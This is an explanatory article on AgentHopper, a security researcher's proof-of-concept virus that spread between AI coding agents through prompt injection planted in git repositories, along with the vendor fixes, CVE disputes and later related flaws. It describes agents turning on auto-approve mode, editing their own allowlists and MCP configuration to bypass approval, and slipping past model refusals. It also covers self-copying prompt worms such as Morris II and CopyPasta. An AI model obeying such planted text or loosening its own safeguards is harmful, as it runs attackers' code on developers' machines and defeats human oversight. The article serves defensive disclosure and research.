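# AgentHopper: a proof-of-concept virus that spread between AI coding agents through git repositories

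## What AgentHopper was and where it came from

AgentHopper is a proof-of-concept virus that spreads from one AI coding agent to another through shared source code. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, built it in the summer of 2025. A coding agent is a language model that can read and write the files of a software project and run commands on the developer's machine. AgentHopper could take over four of them: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. The same planted text worked on all four. An agent that followed the instructions in this text would download and run a small program that copied the text into the developer's other projects, where somebody else's agent might read it.

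Rehberger never used AgentHopper against real users. According to *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides from his December 2025 talk, he let it spread only on a demonstration project, had it ask for his approval as it spread, and limited the download to certain internet addresses. The vendors had patched all four flaws by the time he wrote about the virus.

Embrace The Red announced the virus in the post *AgentHopper* on 29 August 2025. This date follows from Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, which lists the post as the twenty-ninth and last in a series that ran one a day from 1 August. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on language-model software, dates AgentHopper to December 2025 because it cites a later talk.

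### Coding agents and git repositories

A developer asks a coding agent in ordinary language to do something, such as explain a file or fix a bug. The model can't read files or run commands itself, so it writes out a call to a tool that can. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. An agent on a laptop has much of the developer's own access, which can include passwords and the keys for publishing code. Brodt and colleagues think this access is why attackers and researchers turned to coding assistants, which account for seven of the twenty-one incidents from 2025 and January 2026 in their survey.

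The code usually sits in a git repository. Git is a program that tracks changes to files, and a repository is a project's files together with the record of those changes. Each developer keeps a copy, and the team shares another on a hosting service such as GitHub. Developers commit finished work, which records it in their own copy, and then push it to the shared one. Their colleagues pull, which copies the new commits to their own machines. Developers do this all day, often without reading every line they receive, and AgentHopper spread through these same pushes and pulls.

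### Why text in a file can give orders

A language model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the developer's question and the contents of a file as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to treat the first two as instructions and the third as only material to work on. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that exploits this. Someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a code comment, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. Comments are a convenient place to hide instructions because they are notes that programmers write for one another. The computer skips them when it runs the program, so they can contain anything without breaking the code.

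The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In the early cases the attacker was the user, trying to make a chatbot break its rules. Indirect prompt injection followed in 2023 and makes the user the victim. Brodt and colleagues observe that one poisoned file can reach everyone whose software retrieves it. They think the SQL comparison understates the problem, because a planted prompt can reach anything the application has permission to access, while an SQL injection mostly stays inside the database.

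AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, which makes attacks harder. While working on *Amazon Q Developer*, an Embrace The Red post from the same August, Rehberger found that the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude 4, often refused to download files from a remote server, and he had to try several approaches before one worked. But a model has to detect that something is wrong before it can refuse. Coding agents routinely edit settings files and search folders, so a planted instruction to do either looks much like a real one.

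### Approval steps and the ways around them

Vendors therefore put controls outside the model. The main one is the approval step, which vendors call "human in the loop", where an agent must ask its user before it acts. Approving every action would be tiresome, so many agents have an allowlist of commands they may run without asking. Some also have an auto-approve mode, nicknamed "YOLO mode", in which the agent stops asking altogether.

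These choices are stored in configuration files, often in the project folder next to the code. The files set what an agent or editor may do and what it starts automatically. They can also name an MCP server, a helper program that gives an agent extra tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to other software. The agent may start such a program automatically, so anyone who can add one to the configuration can run code on the machine. *MCP Auto-Execution*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a case in which a developer only had to open a malicious repository for this to happen.

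Three of the four flaws behind AgentHopper existed because a coding agent, which writes files as part of its normal work, could also edit its own configuration files.

Rehberger calls the general pattern the "AI Kill Chain". It has three steps: prompt injection, a confused deputy, and automatic tool invocation. A confused deputy is a program with some authority that an outsider tricks into using it on the outsider's behalf. One of the August reports, on Anthropic's agent Claude Code, makes a plain example:

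1. An attacker plants an instruction in something that the agent will read. This is the prompt injection.
2. Claude Code can read the developer's files and the attacker cannot. It follows the instruction and picks out a secret. It is now the confused deputy.
3. Claude Code would normally have to ask before sending anything out. But its allowlist included a few network-diagnostic commands, and these could carry the secret to a server under the attacker's control. The agent ran them without a question, which is the automatic tool invocation.

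Anthropic fixed this flaw within two weeks of Rehberger's report.

In his survey of the August reports, *The Summer of Johann* (2025), Willison emphasizes the word "automatic". Many agents try to stop these attacks by asking a human to confirm each action, so an attacker has to get around that step. Several of the attacks did so by getting the agent to rewrite its own settings so that dangerous commands no longer needed approval.

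### The Month of AI Bugs

AgentHopper closed a series called the Month of AI Bugs. H. D. Moore ran a Month of Browser Bugs in 2006, and others copied the format, usually to put pressure on companies that ignored private reports. Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), the project's home page, lists a similar purpose as one of its aims. Many vendors had fixed what Rehberger reported, and he wanted to draw attention to the ones that did not respond.

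The products included ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Devin, OpenHands, Manus and Cline, along with the other three products that AgentHopper would use. Four posts were devoted to Windsurf, an AI code editor. Some of the flaws let an attacker steal data, and others allowed remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. A conference paper on the project, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities and attributes them more to recurring design failures than to individual mistakes. Products relied on the model's own output as a security control, isolated the agent poorly from the rest of the machine, or had no approval step.

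Willison wrote his survey on 15 August, halfway through. He found that vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but in "an alarming number of cases" they had not done so within the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger allowed. He thought this was mostly because fixing the remaining flaws would have made the tools much less useful. This is an outsider's inference, and Willison does not quote a vendor giving that reason, but it is plausible, since people use agents to browse the web and run commands unattended because the agents do not stop to ask.

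AgentHopper relied on flaws that were easier to fix than the rest of what Rehberger found that month. He thought the most common one, an agent's ability to change its own configuration, was easy to mitigate and that a vendor could catch it at the design stage.

### From Morris II to AgentHopper

Prompts that copy themselves were already more than a year old by the time of AgentHopper. In March 2024, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described an attack called Morris II, named after the worm that Robert Morris released on the early internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant old ones when drafting a new one.

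*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the malicious message into three parts: wording meant to make the model prioritize it over other instructions, an instruction to repeat the whole text in the output, and a payload that does what the attacker wants. The assistant stores the message and later retrieves it as background for a new email. The model then copies the text into that email, together with private details from the victim's mail. The recipient's assistant stores that email in turn. Nobody has to click on anything, but the software must store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

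Cohen and colleagues tested this on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. That rate comes from a controlled setup, so it is weak evidence of how far the attack would spread on a public email system, where nobody has observed it.

AgentHopper needs the model only to start a program, which is ordinary code and copies the virus exactly every time. Morris II relies on the model to reproduce the malicious text in its output at every step, and a model may omit or garble it.

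Brodt and colleagues list three "AI worms" in their survey: AgentHopper, Morris II, and Prompt Infection, an October 2024 demonstration that spread between the agents of a single multi-agent system. Rehberger calls AgentHopper a virus. Viruses and worms both copy themselves, but a virus needs a user to do something before it spreads, and AgentHopper needed a developer to point an agent at an infected file.

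Earlier posts in the series show how Rehberger came to the idea. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, from 12 August, has a short section on building an AI virus. Once attackers can run code on a developer's machine, Rehberger wrote, their malware can add the same instructions to the developer's other git projects and push the changes. Other developers would then unknowingly pass them on. A week later he made the same point about Amazon Q, adding that people who pulled the infected repository would spread the virus further if they interacted with the malicious files.

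By then he had probably been thinking about it for some time. In the AgentHopper post he recalls a few weeks when several popular agents had flaws of this kind at once, and says that while reporting them to the vendors he began to wonder whether one payload could exploit them all. He compares AgentHopper to the viruses he knew from his Commodore Amiga, a 1980s home computer. Those viruses stayed in memory and attached themselves to the next floppy disk inserted.

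Each agent had a different weakness, so Rehberger used a technique he calls conditional prompt injection, in which planted text gives different instructions to different agents or users. He had first described it about a year earlier, with phishing emails aimed at Microsoft Copilot that carried a different payload for each recipient. In AgentHopper, the instructions depended on which agent was reading them.

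### Attacks that came before the post

Criminals and pranksters had targeted coding agents before AgentHopper appeared. Embrace The Red mentions several recent real-world cases without naming them. In some, the attackers pushed information to GitHub.

The best-documented case from that summer involved the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives the attacker's account, which first appeared in 404 Media. By this account, the attacker submitted a change to the extension's public repository on 13 July 2025, obtained administrator credentials, and used them to add a prompt telling the assistant to wipe the user's system and delete their cloud resources. The prompt went out in an official release, version 1.84.0, on 17 July. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000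 times by then.

The wiper did no damage. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that an access token with overly broad permissions allowed the break-in, and that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The attacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security.

This incident was separate from the Amazon Q flaw that AgentHopper used, though the two are easy to confuse, especially since version 1.85 fixed both. The wiper's author got into Amazon's repository and altered the product before it reached users. Rehberger found that Amazon Q, without any tampering, would run an attacker's commands if a developer asked it about a file containing a malicious comment. AWS addressed his reports in a separate bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), on 7 October.

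## The four flaws and how vendors fixed them

GitHub Copilot, Amp Code and AWS Kiro could edit their own configuration and so get around the approval step. Amazon Q Developer skipped the approval step for commands that AWS had classed as read-only, but one of those commands could also start other programs.

### Agents that could change their own settings

In the summer of 2025, Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code could write changes to the open project's files straight to disk, and create new files, without the approval that many editors require. Rehberger recalls on Embrace The Red that this struck him as strange, so he looked for settings in the project folder that an attacker could misuse. He quickly found one that turned on auto-approve mode. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations of the editor included it.

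The planted text contained instructions for Copilot to turn the setting on, which took effect at once, and then run a command, which no longer needed approval. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

The security company Persistent Security found the same flaw independently and also reported it in June. Its *Part III* demonstrates an attack in which a developer asks Copilot to review some code and Copilot obeys instructions in the project's readme file. The attack worked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini. A third researcher, Ari Marzuk, seems to have found the flaw at about the same time.

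Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem, and patched it on 12 August in its monthly security release. The flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue gives no details of the change. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), of the security company Cymulate, write in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* that VS Code does not let its agent alter a project's configuration without explicit approval. This restriction is probably the result of the patch.

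Amp, an agent built by Sourcegraph, kept its allowlist and its list of MCP servers in the user's own settings, outside the project folder. This is normally sensible because most agents can write only inside that folder, but Amp could also write outside it without approval. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* explains that planted text could make Amp add commands to the allowlist or add an MCP server, which Amp started immediately. AgentHopper made Amp add a fake MCP server that downloaded and ran the virus. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days. Rehberger does not describe the fix, but he thinks an agent must not modify critical files without the developer's explicit consent.

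Kiro is AWS's code editor with a built-in agent. Rehberger tested it on 15 July 2025, the day of its release, and reported the same kind of flaw that day. Kiro could write to project files without approval, including the file that contained its allowlist of commands. A single entry in that list could allow every command, and AgentHopper used this route. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes a second route through a separate file that listed MCP servers. Kiro ran the attacker's code as soon as it saved that file.

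Rehberger recommended that Kiro ask before writing any file and that AWS move sensitive options, such as the allowlist, out of the project and into the user's profile. Moving the options would probably not have been enough alone, since Amp already kept its settings in the user's profile and was still vulnerable.

AWS's fix was narrower than the first recommendation. Kiro has two modes, Autopilot and Supervised, and the flaw let Kiro skip approval in both. AWS says the new version asks for approval before these actions in Supervised mode. Autopilot users did not get this protection. There may have been many of them, because Autopilot was the default in early 2026 for projects the user had marked as trusted, according to *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026).

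Rehberger thinks flaws like these matter even without an attacker. An agent that needs a command to finish a task could read its own documentation and work out how to add that command to its allowlist. He is "pretty convinced" that agents will do this in the future. AgentHopper is not evidence for this prediction, because its text told the agents what to change.

### The command that Amazon Q did not ask about

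Amazon Q sorted commands into categories, including read-only, state-changing and destructive, and ran read-only commands without asking for approval. Rehberger found the categories after noticing that a simple network command ran without approval and searching the extension's code for that command's name. The read-only category included a common tool for finding files, which has an option to run another program on whatever it finds. Planted text could therefore get Amazon Q to use the tool to run any program the attacker chose.

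To get past the model's refusals, Rehberger disguised the malware download as a series of harmless-looking steps.

He suggested that Amazon Q ask for approval every time it used the search tool, or at least whenever the command included an option that could start programs or delete files. Judging from the new code, he thought AWS had moved the tool into the category of commands that change something, so Amazon Q now asks every time. Users therefore have to approve some harmless searches, but AWS doesn't have to recognize every dangerous option, which is easy to get wrong. The same update also required approval for two other commands, and a second update on 29 July required it for network commands that could leak data.

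### Dates, versions and severity

| Agent | Reported | Fixed | Fixed version | CVE | Vendor's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 | CVE-2025-53773 | Microsoft, 12 August 2025 |
| Amp Code | Early July 2025 | Within days | Not given | None given | None given |
| Amazon Q Developer | 4 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Language Server 1.22.0 | None | AWS-2025-019, 7 October 2025 |
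| AWS Kiro | 15 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0.1.42 | None | AWS-2025-019, 7 October 2025 |

The fix dates and versions for the two AWS products come from AWS's bulletin. Rehberger gives version 1.85 for Amazon Q and says AWS had fixed Kiro by 5 August. Both Amazon Q numbers are probably right, because Rehberger's 1.85 is a version of the extension that developers install, and the bulletin's 1.22.0 is a version of the language server inside it. The bulletin is inconsistent about Kiro, since it names 0.1.42 as the fix and then lists it as the affected version.

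Microsoft's entry in MITRE's catalogue, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), is also incomplete. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, a different program. Someone searching the catalogue for Visual Studio Code could easily have missed the flaw.

The entry gives an official severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high. Many social media posts, including several that Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) reproduces, give 9.6 instead.

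CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added its assessment on 13 August. It recorded no exploitation, rated the technical impact as "total", and marked the flaw as not automatable. The "not automatable" rating seems at odds with Persistent Security's write-up, which called the flaw "wormable", and with AgentHopper, which Rehberger announced sixteen days later. CISA probably chose it because a user has to take part, a requirement that is also in Microsoft's score and that applied to AgentHopper too. CISA gave the same rating to a similar Kiro flaw the next year, according to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database. But the rating is a poor guide to whether a flaw could support a virus, because the rest of the attack could run by itself once the developer had asked an innocent question.

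### The dispute with AWS

AWS fixed the Amazon Q flaw thirteen days after the report, and Rehberger thanked the team. According to his account on Embrace The Red, AWS asked him to delay publication for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE. The day before he published, AWS decided not to, saying the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger wrote that he didn't know what this meant, and that he found it "a bit alarming" that customers would not hear about a flaw with such serious consequences.

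AWS later took a similar position on Kiro, saying that the attack needs "local system access". Rehberger describes the same attacker as remote, because anyone who controls something Kiro reads, such as source code, an uploaded image or the output of a tool, can trigger the flaw. He argued that such flaws deserve at least a "high" rating and perhaps "critical".

AWS is right that the malicious text has to reach the developer's machine before an agent there can read it. But it can arrive when the developer pulls a colleague's commit or downloads a public project, and neither means that an attacker has already broken in. Microsoft also refers to an attacker executing code "locally" in its entry for Copilot, and it still issued a CVE.

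AWS's later wording also supports Rehberger. In June 2026 it published *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), about another case in which planted instructions could make Kiro write to a dangerous file. This time AWS warned of "remote unauthenticated actors" and assigned a CVE. Kalendarov and colleagues, who found that flaw, give its severity as 8.8. AWS has not applied this view consistently, though. As of July 2026, when Fishbein published her account of a third Kiro flaw she had reported, AWS had declined to issue a CVE for it.

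Many companies rely on the CVE catalogue to learn which software they need to update, so a fix that isn't listed there can leave some of them exposed. The harm was probably smaller for Amazon Q than for a product that users update by hand. AWS told Wiz in 2026 that the language server updates automatically unless a customer's network prevents it.

In an October bulletin, AWS acknowledged Rehberger's posts, described the flaws and told customers which versions to install. The bulletin came almost twelve weeks after the Amazon Q fix and nearly seven weeks after Rehberger published the details of that flaw.

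### Whether the fixes lasted

Rehberger spoke about the flaws in December 2025 at 39C3, the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to heise online's *39C3*, someone in the audience asked about the fixes, and he answered that slightly rewording an attack would not defeat them. This makes sense because an attacker's wording can change what the model requests, but not whether the software gets the user's approval before carrying out the request.

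He also said that prompt injection has no deterministic solution, so vendors should not trust the model. GitHub's own tests support this. The technology news site The Stack reported that Michael Stepankin, a GitHub researcher, found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his attacks best but that he could still trick it reliably. Stepankin concluded that users still have to watch what the model does.

Related flaws, none of which depended on better wording, appeared in Copilot, Kiro and Amazon Q within a year. Some used a different file, and the one in Amazon Q did not need a prompt.

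#### Amazon Q

The Amazon Q flaw, CVE-2026-12957, is the least related to its predecessor. Wiz found in April 2026 that the extension started any MCP server listed in a project file once the developer opened the project and activated Amazon Q. This required no action by the model. The server also inherited the developer's environment, which often includes cloud credentials. The 2025 fix could not have prevented this, because it only changed which of the agent's commands needed approval.

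AWS and Wiz again disagree about what the user had agreed to. AWS says in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the user must first trust the project when the editor asks. Wiz reports that Amazon Q neither checked whether the user had trusted the project nor asked for consent to the servers themselves. Trusting a folder is a different decision from agreeing to run a particular program, and a developer could easily make the first without knowing about the second, though The Hacker News (2026) treats the disagreement as a difference of framing. Amazon Q now shows the command and lets the user reject it. AWS deployed this fix on 12 May, in Language Server 1.65.0, but recommends 1.69.0, which also fixes a second flaw.

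#### GitHub Copilot

Marzuk announced in November 2025 that he had bypassed Microsoft's August patch and that Microsoft had fixed the bypass as CVE-2025-64660. The August flaw had involved the project's settings file. The Hacker News (2025) explains that the new attack had the agent edit a workspace configuration file, which can override those settings. The August patch seems to have protected the settings file, but it left open another file that an attacker could use to do the same damage.

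When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information before the August patch, he told it about other places where Copilot could write something dangerous, including a file of tasks that the editor can run and the list of MCP servers. He later noticed that one agent might also overwrite another's settings, since developers often use several agents and their settings files sit in the same project folder.

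The new flaw was one of more than thirty that Marzuk found in AI code editors and extensions, a group he named IDEsaster. Many of them used old editor features, such as a setting for a helper program's location, and did not involve the agent's own permissions. Marzuk thinks vendors overlooked these features because they had existed for years and seemed safe. The features became much riskier once agents, as well as developers, could change them.

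Microsoft seems to have underrated the problem at first. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), the flaw was first described as a security feature bypass with a severity score of 5.7. Within a week, the description had changed to code execution and the score to 8.0. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the updated description and score in its own *CVE-2025-64660* (2025). VS Code version 1.106.2 fixed the flaw.

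#### AWS Kiro

Kiro had two such flaws in early 2026. Kalendarov and colleagues reported the first, CVE-2026-10591, on 2 February. Kiro could still write to its tasks file without approval, and the editor would run a planted task the next time the developer opened the project. Rehberger had mentioned this file to Microsoft the year before. The attack route was new, but AWS would have closed it in 2025 if it had followed his advice to ask for approval before every write. Kiro 0.11 requires approval for changes to this file and others that can cause code to run.

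Fishbein's discovery comes closest to showing that a patch failed. She and Eran Segal of Kodem Security found that Kiro could still write to a file listing its MCP servers, one of the two routes that Rehberger had reported in July 2025. They hid the instructions in a web page, and the attack succeeded within one or two attempts. Kiro sometimes warned that the configuration had changed, but it loaded the new one whatever the user answered.

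The 2025 fix may never have covered this case. It applied only in Supervised mode, and Fishbein's attack worked with Kiro's default settings. She also used the copy of the file in the user's home folder, and it is unclear whether this is the copy that Rehberger's post describes in Kiro's own folder. Alternatively, a later update could have reopened the hole. A developer who had installed the 2025 fix and kept the default settings was still open to much the same attack.

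AWS told the researchers on 3 April 2026 that it had fixed the flaw, and they confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. In August, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) described another prompt injection flaw in Kiro that could let an attacker steal data after a developer opened a malicious project and sent the agent a message.

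## How the infection moved between repositories

Once one of the four flaws had let AgentHopper's program run on a developer's machine, the infection could spread through that developer's other projects.

### One full cycle

Embrace The Red describes the cycle without naming particular agents. Suppose that the first developer uses GitHub Copilot and the second uses Kiro:

1. The first developer asks Copilot about a file that has the planted text in its opening lines. Copilot reads the text and follows it.
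2. Copilot gets around its approval step, downloads AgentHopper's program and starts it.
3. The program searches the developer's folders for git repositories. In each one it inserts the planted text at the top of the source code, commits the change and force-pushes it to GitHub.
4. The second developer works on one of these projects and pulls the latest code, which now includes the text.
5. The second developer asks Kiro about the code. Kiro reads the text, downloads the same program and starts it, and the program searches this machine for repositories.

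The second machine probably holds projects the first developer never had access to. Developers who work with more than one team could therefore carry the infection from one to the next.

An ordinary push fails if a colleague has added commits that the developer doesn't have yet. A forced push replaces the shared history with the developer's version anyway, so AgentHopper didn't have to fetch and merge other people's work first. A forced push could also reveal the infection. GitHub's *About protected branches* warns that it can remove commits that colleagues have built on and cause conflicts when they try to merge their own changes.

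An ordinary program did the copying, so the model had to obey the planted text only once on each machine. The program could then infect many repositories, including ones the developer had never opened with an agent. It sent no further requests to a model, which meant that a model trained to refuse suspicious requests would have had no further chance to do so.

Every newly captured agent must download the separate program from a server, so shutting down that server would stop new infections, even if the planted text remained in thousands of files. The security company HiddenLayer describes an attack without this weakness, called CopyPasta, which presents the planted text to the agent as a license notice that belongs in every file it edits, but CopyPasta relies on the model to make each copy.

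### One text for four agents

The planted text had separate instructions for each agent. For example, it told Copilot to turn on auto-approve mode and Kiro to change its allowlist. This technique is called "conditional prompt injection", and heise online likens it to the "if" statements used in programming. An agent can usually tell which instructions apply to it because the vendor's system prompt names the product.

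The same method can handle different operating systems, which need different commands. According to the slides for *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger had already used it in his Copilot attack to cover both Windows and macOS.

Rehberger developed the technique on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant separate from GitHub Copilot. Willison (2024) linked to his post about it on 3 March 2024, almost eighteen months before AgentHopper. Rehberger noticed that the assistant received the user's name, job title and manager with each request. Planted text could refer to these details, so an attacker could write an email that did nothing until the chief executive's assistant read it.

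Embrace the Red's *Who Am I?* describes a small test in which Rehberger sent one email, a biography of Albert Einstein with added instructions, to himself and two friends. All three then asked Copilot about it during a video call. Copilot introduced itself to Rehberger as "Copirate", refused one friend access to the message, and gave the other a summary that placed Einstein at the University of Washington instead of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. It followed the instructions meant for each recipient all three times, though three results are weak evidence of how reliable the technique was. Microsoft told Rehberger that the problem did not need immediate attention.

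Separate instructions for each agent help a virus spread because colleagues on the same project often use different tools. Instructions that worked only on Kiro would have stopped spreading at the first team without a Kiro user.

### How Rehberger built and restrained the program

Rehberger had Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, write the program. He asked for a tool that would search a user's folders for git repositories and then carry out a list of steps. The agent wrote it in Go, a programming language that can compile the same program for several operating systems.

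Embrace The Red calls writing the program with Gemini's help "scary simple". That help is less surprising given that finding folders, adding lines to files and committing the result are routine chores, and a model asked to automate them may not detect malware. The harder work was finding four exploitable flaws and writing text that the agents would obey, and Rehberger had done most of that before he started on the program.

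The program required Rehberger's approval before it touched each repository because he did not want it to infect other projects on his machine. He also limited which addresses could download the program, so an outsider's agent that came across the text could not have fetched it.

These measures would have largely contained an accident. However, the text told Copilot and Kiro to loosen their own settings before downloading the program. An outsider's agent could have loosened its settings, failed to download the program, and still left its user less protected.

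### Why it was a virus and could become a worm

In his slides, Rehberger extends his comparison with floppy-disk viruses, which spread when people passed disks around, as developers now share code. Those viruses became active when someone inserted the disk, and AgentHopper became active when someone asked an agent to analyze the code. He calls AgentHopper a virus because both the sharing and the activation depend on users.

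The comparison is less exact for speed and concealment. Someone had to carry a floppy disk to the next computer, while a push makes the infected code available to the whole team at once. But unlike an Amiga owner, a team using git has a record of which account made each change and when, so if it discovers the text, it can trace it and restore the earlier version.

According to the slides, AgentHopper could become a worm if coding agents run in build systems, which are servers that automatically assemble and test a project, often after every push. An agent that reviews code there reads new changes automatically, so an infected push could take over the agent without any action by a user.

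Such agents have since become an ordinary product. In June 2026, GitHub opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows, its system for running them (GitHub, 2026). GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that malicious repository content can manipulate an agent. To limit what a manipulated agent can do, it runs agents in containers behind a firewall, gives them read-only access by default, and allows them to write only through outputs that the project's owners have defined. Under these limits, AgentHopper would have had trouble both downloading its program and pushing its changes. Teams can also run a coding agent directly in an ordinary build workflow, where the protection depends largely on the permissions they give it.

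AgentHopper would have needed some changes to spread through build servers. It looked for repositories in a developer's own folders, while a build server often has a temporary copy of just one project. A worm there would need access to other repositories, perhaps through credentials stored on the server.

### What the demonstration established

Rehberger showed working hops between demonstration repositories. He published a video and, in his post, a picture of a source file on GitHub after a successful hop, with the planted text at the top. This is good evidence that the parts worked together. In the abstract of his December talk, he claims only that the combined flaws "could have led to an AI Virus".

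The post and slides give no infection rate or number of trials, and they describe no test on outside users. Rehberger controlled the repositories and approved each infection, so the demonstration could not show whether a real colleague would pull the code, ask an agent about the infected file, and overlook a block of strange instructions at the top. How far a virus spreads depends heavily on these behaviors.

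### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an infected developer can write to ten repositories. Four of them lack branch protection, a rule that blocks direct or forced changes to important branches. Three other developers pull from each of those four.

| Step | Invented value | Developers left |
|---|---|---|
| Others who pull the infected code | 4 repositories × 3 people | 12 |
| They use a vulnerable agent | 40% | 4.8 |
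| They ask it about an infected file before anyone notices | 30% | 1.44 |
| The attack works | 70% | 1.0 |

Each infected developer therefore infects about one more:

4 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 1.0

Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for diseases. An outbreak tends to grow if the number is above one and dies out if it is below one. If the team protects two more repositories, the result falls to 0.5. Each round of infections is then half the size of the one before, and a single infected developer leads on average to about one further infection in total. If five repositories are unprotected instead of four, the result is 1.26, and the tenth round is about ten times the size of the first infection.

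The real share of unprotected repositories may be higher. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) examined 3,248 scientific software repositories on GitHub. Only 27% blocked forced pushes and branch deletion, and only 15.1% required a reviewer's approval. If eight or nine of the ten repositories were unprotected, each infected developer would infect a little over two others. But almost two thirds of the projects studied were archived or inactive, so fewer people would pull them.

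The calculation also assumes that the four repositories have separate teams. If the same three colleagues work on all four, each has four chances to encounter the text but can be infected only once, so the expected number of new infections falls from 1.0 to about 0.7. It falls further if some of the three are already infected. The average can also understate the risk, because one popular project with hundreds of contributors could keep an outbreak going even if most infected developers infected nobody else.

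The percentages also don't account for time. They would fall as the outbreak went on, because people become more careful once they hear of an attack and vendors release patches. The attack's success rate isn't fixed either. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), an experiment based on twenty real repositories, examines how a coding agent's vulnerability to planted text changes with the wording of the user's request.

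### Which link each defense breaks

Rehberger's post ends with advice for developers, and most of it applies to a particular step in the cycle.

Branch protection can block the push that spreads the virus, which is why the researcher puts it near the top of his list of defenses. By default, GitHub's rule blocks forced pushes but allows ordinary ones. A push made with the force option counts as forced only if it would overwrite commits that the developer doesn't have. If the developer's copy was up to date, GitHub would have treated AgentHopper's push as ordinary and accepted it. To prevent this, the team also has to require that someone else approve each change. Even then, the rule doesn't apply to a repository's administrators unless the team chooses to include them, and many developers are administrators of their own projects. On GitHub's free plan, private repositories can't have the rule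 at all.

A required approval also helps only if a person looks at the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found that at one startup, 27% of merges over two weeks had no approval other than one a coding agent had submitted through a person's account.

A passphrase can also help stop malware from pushing code. Many developers prove their identity to GitHub with an SSH key, a secret file on their own machine. Malware that can read the file can push in the developer's name, but if the key has a passphrase, the file is useless until somebody types it in. GitHub's *Working with SSH key passphrases* explains that developers can avoid typing it each time by keeping the unlocked key in a background program. Malware could then use the key as well, though the developer can limit this by setting the key to expire after a while.

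A signing key is a file that proves who made a commit. A passphrase on the key would stop AgentHopper from signing its commits. This helps only in repositories that reject unsigned commits, which is an optional setting on GitHub.

A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that an agent can reach, can interrupt the cycle earlier. If the sandbox blocks unknown servers, the agent can't download the program. If it contains only the current project, the program finds no other repositories to infect. The agent must not be able to change the sandbox's settings, or an attacker could use the planted text to make it remove the restrictions. At his December talk, Rehberger also recommended agents that run in the cloud, because they are better isolated from the developer's machine.

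Least privilege means giving an agent or an account only the access it needs for its work. It can reduce the number of repositories the virus can reach. A developer who can write to five repositories instead of ten will, other things being equal, pass on half as many infections. Least privilege also affects whether planted text can take over the agent. All four flaws are patched, but a user who turns on auto-approve mode or puts dangerous commands on the allowlist exposes the agent to planted text in much the same way. Patches can't prevent this, and Rehberger advises companies to disable auto-approve modes for everyone.

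Detection shortens the time in which colleagues can ask about an infected file. In the example, halving the 30% would bring the outbreak down to 0.5, the same reduction as protecting two more repositories. GitHub could readily detect the same text appearing in many unrelated projects, and more easily with AgentHopper because its copies are exact. Endpoint security tools, which watch a company's computers for suspicious behavior, might detect a newly downloaded program editing and pushing one repository after another. Rehberger writes that he hopes GitHub and the makers of these tools are considering such threats, but he did not test whether any of them would have caught AgentHopper.

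## Whether such an infection can spread outside a demonstration

AgentHopper's demonstration could not show how often such an attack would work, or whether criminals would choose it. Later experiments measured how readily agents infect one another, mostly through messages rather than shared code. The Miasma worm of June 2026 is the best evidence of what attackers do in practice.

### How often agents pass an infection on

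*Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) presented the CopyPasta attack six days after the AgentHopper post. Yeung hid the attack's text in a comment in a project template's readme, which is not visible on the formatted page, and asked the AI code editor Cursor to create a project from the template. Cursor added the attacker's line of code to the new project and wrote a new readme containing the whole hidden text. The agents Windsurf, Kiro and Aider also copied the text into new files.

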